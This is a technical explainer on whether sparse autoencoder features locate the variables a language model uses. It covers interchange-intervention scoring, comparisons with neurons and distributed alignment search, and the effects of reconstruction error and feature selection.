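# Sparse autoencoder features as locations of the variables a language model uses

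## What it means for a feature to hold a variable the model uses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector from inside a language model, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long, and rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers call the entries of the longer list features. SAEs have become a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, largely because people can often describe in a few words what kind of text makes a feature active.

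A description of when a feature is active does not settle what the feature does. Suppose an SAE has a feature that is active whenever a text mentions a city in Asia. The language model may use this feature when someone asks which continent Tokyo is in, or it may get the answer from somewhere else, with the feature merely correlating with the continent. To tell these cases apart, researchers can change the feature's value, run the rest of the model's computation, and check whether its answers about the continent change while its other answers stay the same. If so, there is a good case that the feature holds a variable the model uses. In practice, researchers run the experiment on sets of features, since it may take several to represent one concept.

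### The residual stream and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every block reads from it through a linear map and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. In Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023), the vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers. A later layer can use what an earlier layer computed only if this vector carries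 it, so the residual stream is an obvious place to look for variables.

In *MIB*, the paper behind the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a vector inside the model, including a coordinate of the residual stream. Other researchers reserve the word for the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, which are better called MLP neurons. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which gives it a reason to mean something by itself. This reason doesn't apply to residual-stream coordinates, because every block reads and writes through linear maps. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the maps to match, and get a model with identical behaviour and completely different coordinates.

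Real models depart somewhat from this theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined coordinates whose values are far more extreme than randomly chosen axes would produce. They tentatively attributed these values to the Adam training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. So the neurons of the residual stream are a nearly arbitrary set of axes, with some structure left over from training.

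Even MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. On this account, the directions overlap but interfere little, because only a few concepts are present at once. The residual stream has even less room, since a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and every block writes to the same stream.

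Researchers reopened the question of whether MLP neurons are good units in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) in one open model have one main job. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that larger models need more MLP neurons per token. Little of this carries over to the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition happens in the stream and not in the MLP neurons. If so, single coordinates of the stream could be poor units even if MLP neurons are good ones.

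### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If concepts are directions, and only a few are present at once, then one can try to recover them by writing each activation vector $x$ as a short sum:

$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and $b_d$ is a constant vector. An SAE learns the directions, along with a quick way of finding the strengths. Its encoder produces the sparse code $f$ and its decoder turns the code back into a vector $\hat{x}$:

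$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature, and the row measures how well the input matches the pattern for that feature. The number in $b_e$ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU sets anything negative to zero, so a weak match leaves the feature off. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions $d_i$. Training minimises

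$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 \Big)$$

over a large collection $X$ of activation vectors. The left-hand term punishes a bad rebuild. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths and so pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity is worth in lost accuracy. The rebuild is never perfect, and this reconstruction error causes trouble as soon as anyone uses an SAE to edit a model.

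The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary, and the designer chooses its size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 MLP neurons. For *RAVEL*, a benchmark for separating the facts that a model stores about one entity, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used 16,384 features for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 2 7B.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct a language model's activation vectors sparsely. Its loss doesn't refer to concepts such as cities or continents, or to what the model does next with those vectors. Whether its features match the variables the model uses is therefore an empirical question about the model that has to be tested.

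### Swapping a variable between two prompts

The check starts with a guess about how the model works. For questions about cities, Mueller and colleagues write this guess as a small causal model, a diagram of quantities, called causal variables, in which some determine others. The prompt determines the city's country, continent and language, and which of these the question is about. The output is the value of that attribute. The claim under test is that some set of features inside the language model plays the role of one variable, such as the continent.

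A capable model completes the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". To test whether certain features hold the continent, the experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and records the values of those features at the token for Tokyo. The experimenter then runs the model on the base prompt and, at the same layer, overwrites those features at the token for Paris with the recorded values. All other features keep their Paris values, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the features hold the continent, the model should now answer "Asia".

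The same edit must not change answers that don't depend on the continent. On the base prompt "People in Paris speak", with the same features copied from the same source, the model should still answer "French". If it answers "Japanese", the features encode more than the continent.

This operation is an interchange intervention, or swap for short. Huang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x') = \tau\big(\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow \mathrm{GetFeature}(\mathcal{M}(x'),\,F)}(x)\big)$$

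where $\mathcal{M}$ is the language model, $F$ the chosen features, $x$ the base prompt, $x'$ the source prompt, and $\tau$ picks out the token that the model predicts. The arrow means "set to". An experimenter could also set the features to zero or to some invented number, but the model might never produce such a value on any input, and its reaction would then be hard to interpret. A swap only uses values that the model really does produce.

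The source prompt in this example doesn't mention a continent, which makes the test harder to pass by accident. Copying the vector at the final token of "Tokyo is in the continent of" could carry over a partly computed answer. The vector at the city's token comes earlier. A language model processes text from left to right, so at "Paris" in "Paris is in the continent of" it has not yet reached the question. Its information about the city's continent, country and language therefore has to be in that vector together, and the experimenter has to find the part that holds only the continent.

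### Scoring a swap

Huang and colleagues turn the two requirements into two scores. Let $A$ be the target attribute (continent), $F_A$ the features supposed to hold it, $E$ the base entity (Paris) and $E'$ the source entity (Tokyo), and write $A_E$ for the value of $A$ for $E$. The Cause score is the share of swaps that move the target attribute to the source's value:

$$\mathrm{Cause} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F_A, x, x') = A_{E'}\big]$$

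The base prompts $x$ here all ask about $A$. For the Isolation score the base prompts $x^*$ ask about some other attribute $A^*$, and the answer should stay where it was. The score averages over all the other attributes in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{Iso} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A} \setminus \{A\}|} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F_A, x^*, x') = A^*_E\big]$$

The Disentangle score is the plain average:

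$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso})$$

This kind of average has a floor that is easy to overlook. The table gives made-up results for four ways of swapping "continent" from Tokyo into Paris.

| What the swap does | Continent (should become Asia) | Country (should stay France) | Language (should stay French) | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
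| Replaces the whole vector | Asia | Japan | Japanese | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Changes nothing | Europe | France | French | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Changes continent and country | Asia | Japan | French | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Changes the continent only | Asia | France | French | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Swapping the full vector replaces every attribute of Paris with Tokyo's, and making no edit changes none of them. Both score 50%, although neither locates a variable. A Disentangle score of 60% is a modest result, and it could come from a method that changes nearly everything or one that changes very little, so the two scores it averages are worth reading separately. An edit can also score below 50% if it damages the vector so badly that the model gives neither the old answer nor the new one, which lowers both scores.

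A score of 100% may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the method. If the model computes a city's continent from its country in a later layer, changing the country to Japan will also make the continent Asia. The Isolation score counts this as a failure, even when the features are exactly the ones the model uses for the country. Huang and colleagues accept this possibility and treat a pair of attributes that no method can separate as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

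Cause and Isolation suit questions where the right answer after a swap is either the base's answer or the source's. Other variables need a more general score. Mueller and colleagues test whether models add two-digit numbers with a carry-the-one variable. With base "17+25=" and source "30+47=", the base has a carry of 1 and the source has a carry of 0. Swapping only the carry should give 32, which is the correct answer to neither sum. Interchange intervention accuracy covers cases like this by asking how often the language model $\mathcal{N}$ and the causal model $\mathcal{H}$ agree after matching swaps:

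$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(b,s) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \mathrm{Get}(\mathcal{N}(s),\, \Pi_X)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow \mathrm{Get}(\mathcal{H}(s),\, X)}(b)\Big]$$

Here $b$ is a base prompt, $s$ a source prompt, $X$ the variable, and $\Pi_X$ the features that supposedly hold it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives the standard reading of a perfect score for every variable, which is that all possible interventions have the same effect in the language model and in the proposed account. In Mueller and colleagues' city questions, half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another. On that mix, the accuracy is close to a Disentangle score, and a clean full-vector swap gets 50% on both.

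### Four choices in every test

Every experiment of this kind fixes four things, and a low score can come from any of them.

The experimenter has to choose the layer and token at which to make the swap. Huang and colleagues examine the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, one layer at a time. If the model stores the continent at some other token, the experimenter won't find it at this one, whatever features they choose.

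Mueller and colleagues describe the available features with a function that maps the activation vector into a new set of coordinates and back. For neurons, the function leaves the vector unchanged. For a learned rotation, it is multiplication by a matrix, which can be undone exactly. For an SAE, it is the encoder, which the decoder undoes only approximately.

Researchers must also choose a subset of features for an attribute such as "continent", because a dictionary's 16,384 features are unlabeled. Huang and colleagues train a simple classifier to predict the attribute and keep the features to which it gives nonzero weight. Later researchers train a binary mask, which is an on/off switch for each feature. Choosing more features generally raises Cause and lowers Isolation.

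The remaining choice is the score, including how to summarise it across layers. A method can look quite different when judged by its best layer than by its average over all layers.

A poor result for SAE features may thus mean that the dictionary lacks the variable, that the selection step missed it, or that the variable was never at that layer and token. Changing only the candidate features, while keeping the location, selection method and score the same, helps narrow down the cause. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) compares SAE features, neurons and learned directions this way, with the same kind of mask trained over each.

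### Neurons as the baseline, DAS as the upper reference

Neurons are the natural baseline because they need no extra training and swapping their values introduces no reconstruction error. An SAE takes a great deal of data and computing to train, so if its features locate variables no better than neurons do, it is hard to see what it contributes to this task.

There is also good reason to expect raw coordinates to do badly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, make the point with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

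$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero, and it gets all four cases right. If $h_1$ holds the first input, then replacing its value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1) should change the first input from 0 to 1 and the answer to "true". The source gives $h_1 = 0.60$, the base keeps $h_2 = 0.94$, and $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$. The answer is still "false", so no individual neuron holds a variable for the first input.

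Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees, though, gives exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $x_1$ lies along a direction that involves both neurons. If we swap this first coordinate and rotate forward again, the total is $0.60 + 1.28 - 1.8 = 0.08$, and the answer is "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues built on this observation, learns the rotation. It starts from a random orthogonal matrix $R$, treats the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated vector $Rh$ as the variable, swaps them, and rotates back. With $R_k$ for the first $k$ rows of $R$, the edited base vector is

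$$h_b' = h_b + R_k^{\top} R_k\,(h_s - h_b)$$

so the base vector takes on the source's values inside a $k$-dimensional subspace and keeps its own everywhere else. Training adjusts $R$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow \mathrm{get}(\mathcal{M},\,s,\,F)}(b),\; y\big)$$

where $y$ is the output that the causal model predicts after the swap, and the cross-entropy CE is large when the language model gives $y$ a low probability. For a continent swap from Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of", $y$ is "Asia". If the training examples contained only cases like that one, DAS could settle on a subspace that changes the language as well. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second term in a multi-task version, with examples such as "People in Paris speak" where $y$ stays "French".

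DAS gets supervision during training that an SAE does not. For every pair of prompts, DAS is given the output that a correct swap should produce, and it adjusts its directions to make the model give that output. An SAE trains on unlabelled activation vectors, and labelled examples are used only afterwards, to pick features from the finished dictionary. DAS also learns its directions for one variable at one place, while the same SAE dictionary has to be used for every question about that layer. It therefore makes little sense to compare the two as equals, and Chaudhary and Geiger call DAS a "skyline", an indication of what is achievable. DAS is not a strict ceiling, since it can train badly, and Mueller and colleagues report cases where a mask over neurons scores higher.

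Where DAS, the skyline, scores well, the variable exists as a linear subspace of the activation vector at that layer and token. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that an SAE whose features spanned the same subspace could do equally well, so if an SAE scores lower there, the reason cannot be that the model lacks the variable.

People expected roughly this of SAEs, whose features are meant to stand for one concept each. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such methods should intuitively have a significant advantage over sets of neurons, but that nobody had benchmarked them. To test this expectation for any model, layer and variable, we can measure whether a selected set of SAE features scores higher than a selected set of neurons, and how much of the gap in score between the neurons and DAS it closes.

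## Swapping a variable's value through a sparse autoencoder

To swap neurons, an experimenter copies their values from one activation vector into another. Swapping SAE features takes more steps because the language model has only the activation vector, not a list of features to overwrite. The experimenter has to encode the vector into features, change some of them, and decode the result back into an activation vector. This process loses some of the information in the original vector, and researchers disagree about how to handle the loss.

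### The steps of a swap

For example, the base prompt could be "Paris is in the continent of", the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city", and $S$ a set of features that supposedly holds the continent.

1. Run the model on the source prompt up to the chosen layer, take the activation vector $x_s$ at the token for Tokyo, and encode it into the sparse code $f^s$.
2. Run the model on the base prompt up to the same layer, take the vector $x_b$ at the token for Paris, and encode it into $f^b$.
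3. Build a mixed code that has the values of $f^s$ for the features in $S$ and the values of $f^b$ for all the others.
4. Decode the mixed code into an activation vector.
5. Put this vector in the place of $x_b$ and run the remaining layers.

Most of the dictionary's features have no effect on a given swap. In Chaudhary and Geiger's experiments on GPT-2 small, 97% to 98% of each SAE's features were inactive at the city's token in layer 1. A feature that is inactive for both cities is zero before and after the swap, whether or not it belongs to $S$.

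Only features active for at least one of the cities matter. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for Asia and another for Europe. Copying Tokyo's values for both features turns the Asia feature on and the Europe feature off. If $S$ contained only the Asia feature, the edited vector would mark Paris as being in both continents, and the model might give either answer.

A set of SAE features may have to be large simply because the variable has many possible values. The answers to Huang and colleagues' questions about cities include 6 continents, 158 countries and 317 longitudes. ReLU keeps a feature's value at zero or above, so a feature can't mean France when it is positive and Japan when it is negative. A dictionary with one feature per country would need about 158 features to represent "country", which is only about 1% of the 16,384 features in their SAE.

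### What the swap adds to the base vector

The decoder doesn't return exactly the vector that went into the encoder. Write $\hat{x}_b$ and $\hat{x}_s$ for the rebuilt versions of the two vectors, and $e_b$ and $e_s$ for the parts that the SAE fails to rebuild:

$$x_b = \hat{x}_b + e_b, \qquad x_s = \hat{x}_s + e_s$$

The decoder adds up directions, so decoding the mixed code gives the rebuilt base vector plus a correction for each chosen feature:

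$$b_d + \sum_{i \in S} f^s_i d_i + \sum_{i \notin S} f^b_i d_i \;=\; \hat{x}_b + \sum_{i \in S} (f^s_i - f^b_i)\, d_i$$

The experimenter can put this vector into the model as it stands, which drops the error $e_b$, or can add $e_b$ back first. Since $\hat{x}_b + e_b = x_b$, adding it back gives

$$x_b' = x_b + \sum_{i \in S} (f^s_i - f^b_i)\, d_i$$

If the swap keeps the reconstruction error, it moves the model's own vector $x_b$ along the direction of each feature in $S$ by the feature's value on the source minus its value on the base, so an empty $S$ changes nothing. If it drops the error, even an empty $S$ changes the vector from $x_b$ to its reconstruction $\hat{x}_b$.

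Steering, another common use of SAE features, is similar. The code in Stanford NLP's *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, which works with SAEs for Google's Gemma models, multiplies a feature's direction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the model's vector. This also preserves the reconstruction error, because the model's vector never goes through the decoder. But steering doesn't subtract the feature's existing value, and the experimenter picks the strength by hand. A swap takes both the value it subtracts and the value it adds from real prompts.

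Now let $S$ contain every feature. The sum becomes $\hat{x}_s - \hat{x}_b$, and the edited vector is

$$x_b' = x_b + \hat{x}_s - \hat{x}_b = \hat{x}_s + e_b = x_s - e_s + e_b$$

Replacing all of Paris's features with Tokyo's gives Tokyo's vector, but with Paris's reconstruction error in place of Tokyo's. If the two errors are equal, the swap is exact, so anything the SAE leaves out equally for every city does not affect the swap. Otherwise, the result differs from Tokyo's vector by the difference between the errors.

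This problem does not arise with neurons, because swapping all of them replaces $x_b$ with $x_s$ exactly, which is the full-vector swap. It does not arise with DAS either. DAS gives the base vector the source's values inside a learned subspace, and if that subspace is the whole space, the result is $x_s$.

### A worked example

Suppose activation vectors have two coordinates and the SAE has two features, whose directions lie along the axes. The base vector is $(4, 1)$, and the SAE reconstructs it as $(3.5, 1)$. The source vector is $(1, 5)$, and the SAE reconstructs it as $(1, 4)$. The reconstruction errors are $e_b = (0.5, 0)$ and $e_s = (0, 1)$.

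Swapping feature 2 alone replaces the second entry of the base's code $(3.5, 1)$ with the source's value, 4. The decoder returns $(3.5, 4)$, and adding the base's error gives $(4, 4)$. The formula gives the same answer directly, since feature 2 changes by $4 - 1 = 3$ and $(4, 1) + 3 \cdot (0, 1) = (4, 4)$.

| What the swap replaces | SAE features, error kept | SAE features, error dropped | Neurons |
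|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 1) | (3.5, 1) | (4, 1) |
| The second entry only | (4, 4) | (3.5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| Both entries | (1.5, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 5) |

Changing both features and keeping the error gives $(1.5, 4)$, while the true source vector is $(1, 5)$. The second coordinate is one unit too low, and the first is half a unit too high because some of the base remains.

Whether this matters depends on how later layers use the vector. Suppose the first coordinate carries the language and the second the continent, and the model answers "French" when the first is above 3.75 and "Asia" when the second is above 3. Swapping feature 2 and keeping the error gives $(4, 4)$, so the model correctly answers both "French" and "Asia". Dropping the error gives $(3.5, 4)$, so the model no longer answers "French", even though the swap left the language feature unchanged. If "Asia" required a second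 coordinate above 4.5, the SAE swap would fail whether or not the error was kept, while the neuron swap would still succeed.

The neurons do perfectly here only because the example puts each variable on its own axis, which a real model is unlikely to do.

The example also leaves out that the directions in a real dictionary, such as an SAE with 16,384 features for 4,096 coordinates, can't all be perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, moving the vector 3 units along one also moves it 0.9 units along the other. A later layer that reads the second direction could respond to this, which would lower the Isolation score even though the swap didn't change the second feature's entry in the code.

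### The limit on Cause

The source prompt affects the edited vector only through its code $f^s$, whether the error is kept or dropped. This limits the Cause score. If Tokyo and Madrid had identical codes and differed only in their errors, swapping from either one would produce the same edited vector, so the model would give the same answer. That answer can't be both "Asia" and "Europe", so at least one of the swaps would fail, whichever features the experimenter chooses.

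Two cities will hardly ever have identical codes in practice. But if their codes differ only in ways that later layers don't treat as a difference in continent, the result is the same as if the codes were identical.

Some error is built into the way an SAE learns. Consider a single feature whose direction has length 1 and whose true strength on some input is $a$. If the SAE gives it the strength $f$, the training loss from the standard SAE is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$. This is smallest at

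$$f = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate every feature's strength and drop weak features. With $\lambda = 1$, for example, a true strength of 5 becomes 4.5, and 0.4 becomes zero.

The shortfall cancels out for a feature that is active on both prompts, because the swap uses only the difference between the two values, but it doesn't cancel for a feature that is active on only one. Suppose the Europe feature has a true strength of 5 on the Paris prompt, and the Asia feature has a true strength of 5 on the Tokyo prompt. With the error kept, the swap removes 4.5 units of Europe and adds 4.5 units of Asia, and the remaining half unit of Europe stays in the vector as part of $e_b$.

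Other kinds of SAE discard weak features by different rules. The OpenAI SAE that Chaudhary and Geiger tested keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, and the encoder in Stanford NLP's code sets activations below a threshold to zero. Any of these SAEs can discard a variable that the model represents weakly.

The size of an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much the error interferes with swapping a variable's value. Training measures the error as a squared distance, which treats every direction in the vector alike, but a variable such as the continent may take up very few directions. If the continent accounts for 1% of a vector's squared length, an SAE can rebuild the other 99% perfectly and still make a continent swap impossible. A large error can also be harmless if it lies in directions that the model doesn't use for the question it is answering.

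### Keeping or dropping the error

Huang and colleagues map features back to activations using the decoder alone, with no error term. The swap as they define it therefore gives the model the reconstructed vector without the SAE's reconstruction error. They warn that the SAE is truly invertible only if its reconstruction loss is zero, and that the larger the loss, the less faithful the method is to the model under study. Among the methods they compare, this problem affects only the SAE, since the others use orthogonal matrices, which can be inverted exactly.

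In MIB, Mueller and colleagues keep the base's error and add it back after decoding, so their SAE swap matches the formula for $x_b'$ above.

Chaudhary and Geiger give the encoder, the decoder and the rule for mixing the base's features with the source's, but they don't state which convention they used for the error. With the error kept, a mask that selects nothing leaves the model unchanged and gets a Disentangle score of 50%. At layer 1, the SAE released by Joseph Bloom scored 43% and 45%, which is easier to explain if the error was missing. This is weak evidence, because training can also produce a mask that does worse than selecting nothing.

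Results from one of the two Apollo SAEs in the same experiment, trained partly to preserve the model's later activations and its output, suggest the opposite. When the model ran on this SAE's rebuilt vectors without any swap, it got at most 1% of the city questions right. Yet after the continent features were swapped, it still named the correct country 82% of the time. It is hard to see how the model could do that from the decoder's output alone. Either the experiment kept the SAE's reconstruction error, or one of the two measurements is wrong. The paper's text and results don't settle which, so the answer has to be checked in the code, SAE-Ravel, which Chaudhary lists on GitHub as the paper's official repository.

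Keeping or dropping the SAE's reconstruction error affects Isolation most directly. If the error is kept, any attribute that the SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its base value, whatever the experimenter does to the features. Suppose a dictionary contains nothing about language. Swapping its continent features, or all of its features, will leave the model answering "French" for Paris. The SAE then gets a perfect score for isolating continent from language, even though it doesn't represent language at all. When the error is kept, a high Isolation score is weaker evidence than it looks unless swapping features from the same dictionary can also change the other attribute.

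If the intervention leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, the Isolation score depends on the quality of the reconstruction as well as the choice of features. The model has to answer every question from the rebuilt vector, so if the SAE loses the information about language, the model will get the language question wrong even when the experimenter picks the continent features perfectly. In GPT-2 small, the damage from reconstruction alone ranges from slight to nearly total, depending on the SAE.

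Dropping the error has a less predictable effect on Cause. The error contains whatever information about the base's continent the SAE didn't reconstruct, and this works against the swap, so dropping the error should help. In the worked example, swapping both features gives a vector closer to the true source vector when the error is dropped. But the error can also contain information the model needs to answer at all, such as whether the token is the name of a city, and then dropping it lowers Cause as well.

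Keeping the error is better for testing whether a set of features holds a variable. The experiment then concerns the model as it really runs, and every change in its answers comes from the swapped features. Dropping the error can still make sense when someone proposes an SAE as a complete description of a layer, because the error then contains whatever the description missed, and passing it through to the model hides the omission. Researchers who drop the error should at least report the scores for an empty swap, which show how much of the damage was there before any feature changed.

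### Lost variables and scattered variables

If swapping the chosen features rarely changes the continent the model outputs, but swapping the full vector at the same layer and token does, the SAE may have failed to capture the continent, so that no set of its features would work. Alternatively, the continent may be spread over many features, and the experimenter chose too few.

The measurement that separates these cases is a swap of every feature with the base's error kept, which we can compare with the full-vector swap. The difference between the source and base vectors splits exactly into a part that the features carry and a part that they don't:

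$$x_s - x_b = (\hat{x}_s - \hat{x}_b) + (e_s - e_b)$$

Swapping every feature adds the part in the first bracket to the base vector. If this changes the answer to "Asia" about as often as the full-vector swap does, the dictionary holds the continent in some form. If it rarely changes the answer, the dictionary has either lost the continent or kept too little of it to outweigh what remains of the base's continent in its reconstruction error.

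To check this, one can swap the errors and leave all the features alone. This adds the part in the second bracket, so if the model now answers "Asia", the continent was in what the SAE failed to rebuild. In the worked example, the second coordinate has to rise by 4 to match the source, of which the features supply 3 and the errors 1. A variable can also be split between the features and the errors so that neither swap alone changes the answer, even though the full-vector swap does.

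Swapping every feature doesn't give a strict upper bound on the Cause score, because a smaller set could score higher by leaving out features that happen to push the answer the wrong way. But if swapping every feature works, reconstruction error can't explain why a smaller set fails.

Training a classifier is an easier but less reliable test. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the raw activation vectors at layer 7 of Llama 2 7B. On cities outside the training data, the classifiers got the continent right 96% of the time, the country 78% and the latitude 18%. One could train the same kind of classifier on an SAE's code and look for a drop in accuracy. The test cities have to be new because the classifiers scored 100% for all six attributes on cities in the training data, which a lookup table from city to answer could also do. Even with new cities, a classifier only shows that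 the code contains the information, possibly in features that later layers ignore.

When swapping every feature succeeds, the next step is to start with a small set and enlarge it, measuring Cause and Isolation separately. A variable that the SAE spreads over several hundred features may still be separable. If Asia is the combined effect of many features unrelated to language or country, Cause rises slowly as the set grows and Isolation stays high. The set then holds the variable, although it is hard to find and describe.

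The outcome is worse if the features don't match the variable at all. For example, if a dictionary has a separate feature for each city, the direction of the Tokyo feature contains the continent (Asia), country (Japan) and language (Japanese) together. Turning off Paris and turning on Tokyo therefore changes all three at once. The dictionary is missing no information, and swapping every feature works perfectly, but no subset of features changes the continent without also changing the language.

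To match DAS, an SAE therefore needs a subset of features whose directions span the subspace that DAS finds and stay inside it, so that swapping those features changes the continent and nothing else. Spanning the subspace is not enough. The whole dictionary does that almost automatically, since it has many more features than the vector has coordinates.

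## How features are chosen for a variable

Swapping every feature in a dictionary changes a city's continent, country and language together, so testing one of these variables requires choosing a subset of features. SAE features come without labels, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has far too many subsets to try. Researchers have trained classifiers to find the features that predict an attribute, learned an on/off switch for each feature from the results of swaps, and measured each feature's effect on the model's output. These methods can pick different features from the same dictionary, so an SAE's score depends partly on the selection method.

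### Picking the features that predict the attribute

Huang and colleagues chose SAE features with a classifier. For "continent", they take the SAE's code at the last token of each city's name and train a linear classifier to predict the city's continent from it. The objective has the general form

$$\min_{V}\; \sum_{E} \ell\big(V f(E),\, A_E\big) + \alpha \lVert V \rVert_1$$

where $f(E)$ is the code for city $E$, $A_E$ is its continent, and $V$ holds one weight per feature for each possible answer. The loss $\ell$ punishes wrong predictions. The L1 term adds up the sizes of the weights and drives most of them to exactly zero, just as the SAE's own penalty does to feature strengths. The features whose weight exceeds a small threshold become the set to swap.

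With a larger $\alpha$, fewer features are kept. Huang and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ for each attribute and kept the one with the best Disentangle score on development data. The best value differed between attributes. Across the methods they compared, the sets ranged from about 1% to about half of the available dimensions, which for this SAE would be roughly 160 to 8,000 features.

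The experimenter uses swaps in this procedure only to pick $\alpha$. Training the classifier takes little compute because it doesn't involve running the rest of the language model, but for the same reason its training objective differs from what the swaps test.

A feature that is active only for cities in Japan predicts "Asia" perfectly for those cities. If the dictionary also has a reliable Asia feature, the L1 term favours it, because a single weight then covers every Asian city. If the Asia feature is missing or unreliable, the classifier can combine country features to predict the continent instead. Swapping those features changes the country along with the continent, and the classifier's objective does not penalize this.

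Redundant features cause the opposite failure. If two features both mark European cities, the classifier needs only one of them, and the penalty pushes it to drop the other. A swap from Tokyo into Paris then turns off one Europe feature and leaves the other on, so it can fail to change the answer even when the classifier is perfectly accurate.

Huang and colleagues' results for "language" look like this second failure. Swapping the features that the classifier chose changed the model's answer only 5% of the time, although a classifier trained on the raw activation vector nine layers earlier correctly predicted the language for 60% of new cities. The SAE may also have lost information about the language when it reconstructed the vector, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

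The choice of procedure also makes the comparison with neurons in RAVEL harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues chose neurons with masks trained on the outcomes of swaps, but chose SAE features with a classifier trained without swap outcomes. A gap between the two could therefore come from the features or from the selection. The comparison with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most, is cleaner because the same kind of classifier selected them. SAE features scored higher than principal components.

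### Features that predict without causing

Two studies from 2026 show how far a feature's statistical association with something can be from a role in producing it.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for SAE features that distinguish GPT-2 small's mistakes from its successes on indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small got 239 of 300 prompts right. For each of the 24,576 features in Joseph Bloom's layer-8 SAE, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the average activation on the 61 failures with the average on the successes.

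One feature stood out because it was active on 42 of the failures and only 3 of the successes, and its averages on the two groups were 2.93 standard deviations apart. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, describes it as responding to cryptographic keys. It was active mostly on failures because the object changing hands was "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those.

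Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the model fails because it confuses house keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. They subtracted the contribution of the feature that best predicted failure from the residual stream at every token of the 45 prompts. This did not prevent the failures, and the number of correct answers went from three to two.

They also repeated the analysis on prompts generated with five different random seeds. GPT-2 small still had trouble with "the keys" in all five, failing 75% to 93% of the time, but the cryptographic-keys feature ranked first in only one. In the original run, the ten strongest features distinguished failures from successes about equally well, with the averages for the two groups 2.66 to 2.93 standard deviations apart. Many features carried nearly the same signal, so small differences between samples decided which came first. A classifier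 with an L1 penalty has the same problem when choosing among near-duplicate features.

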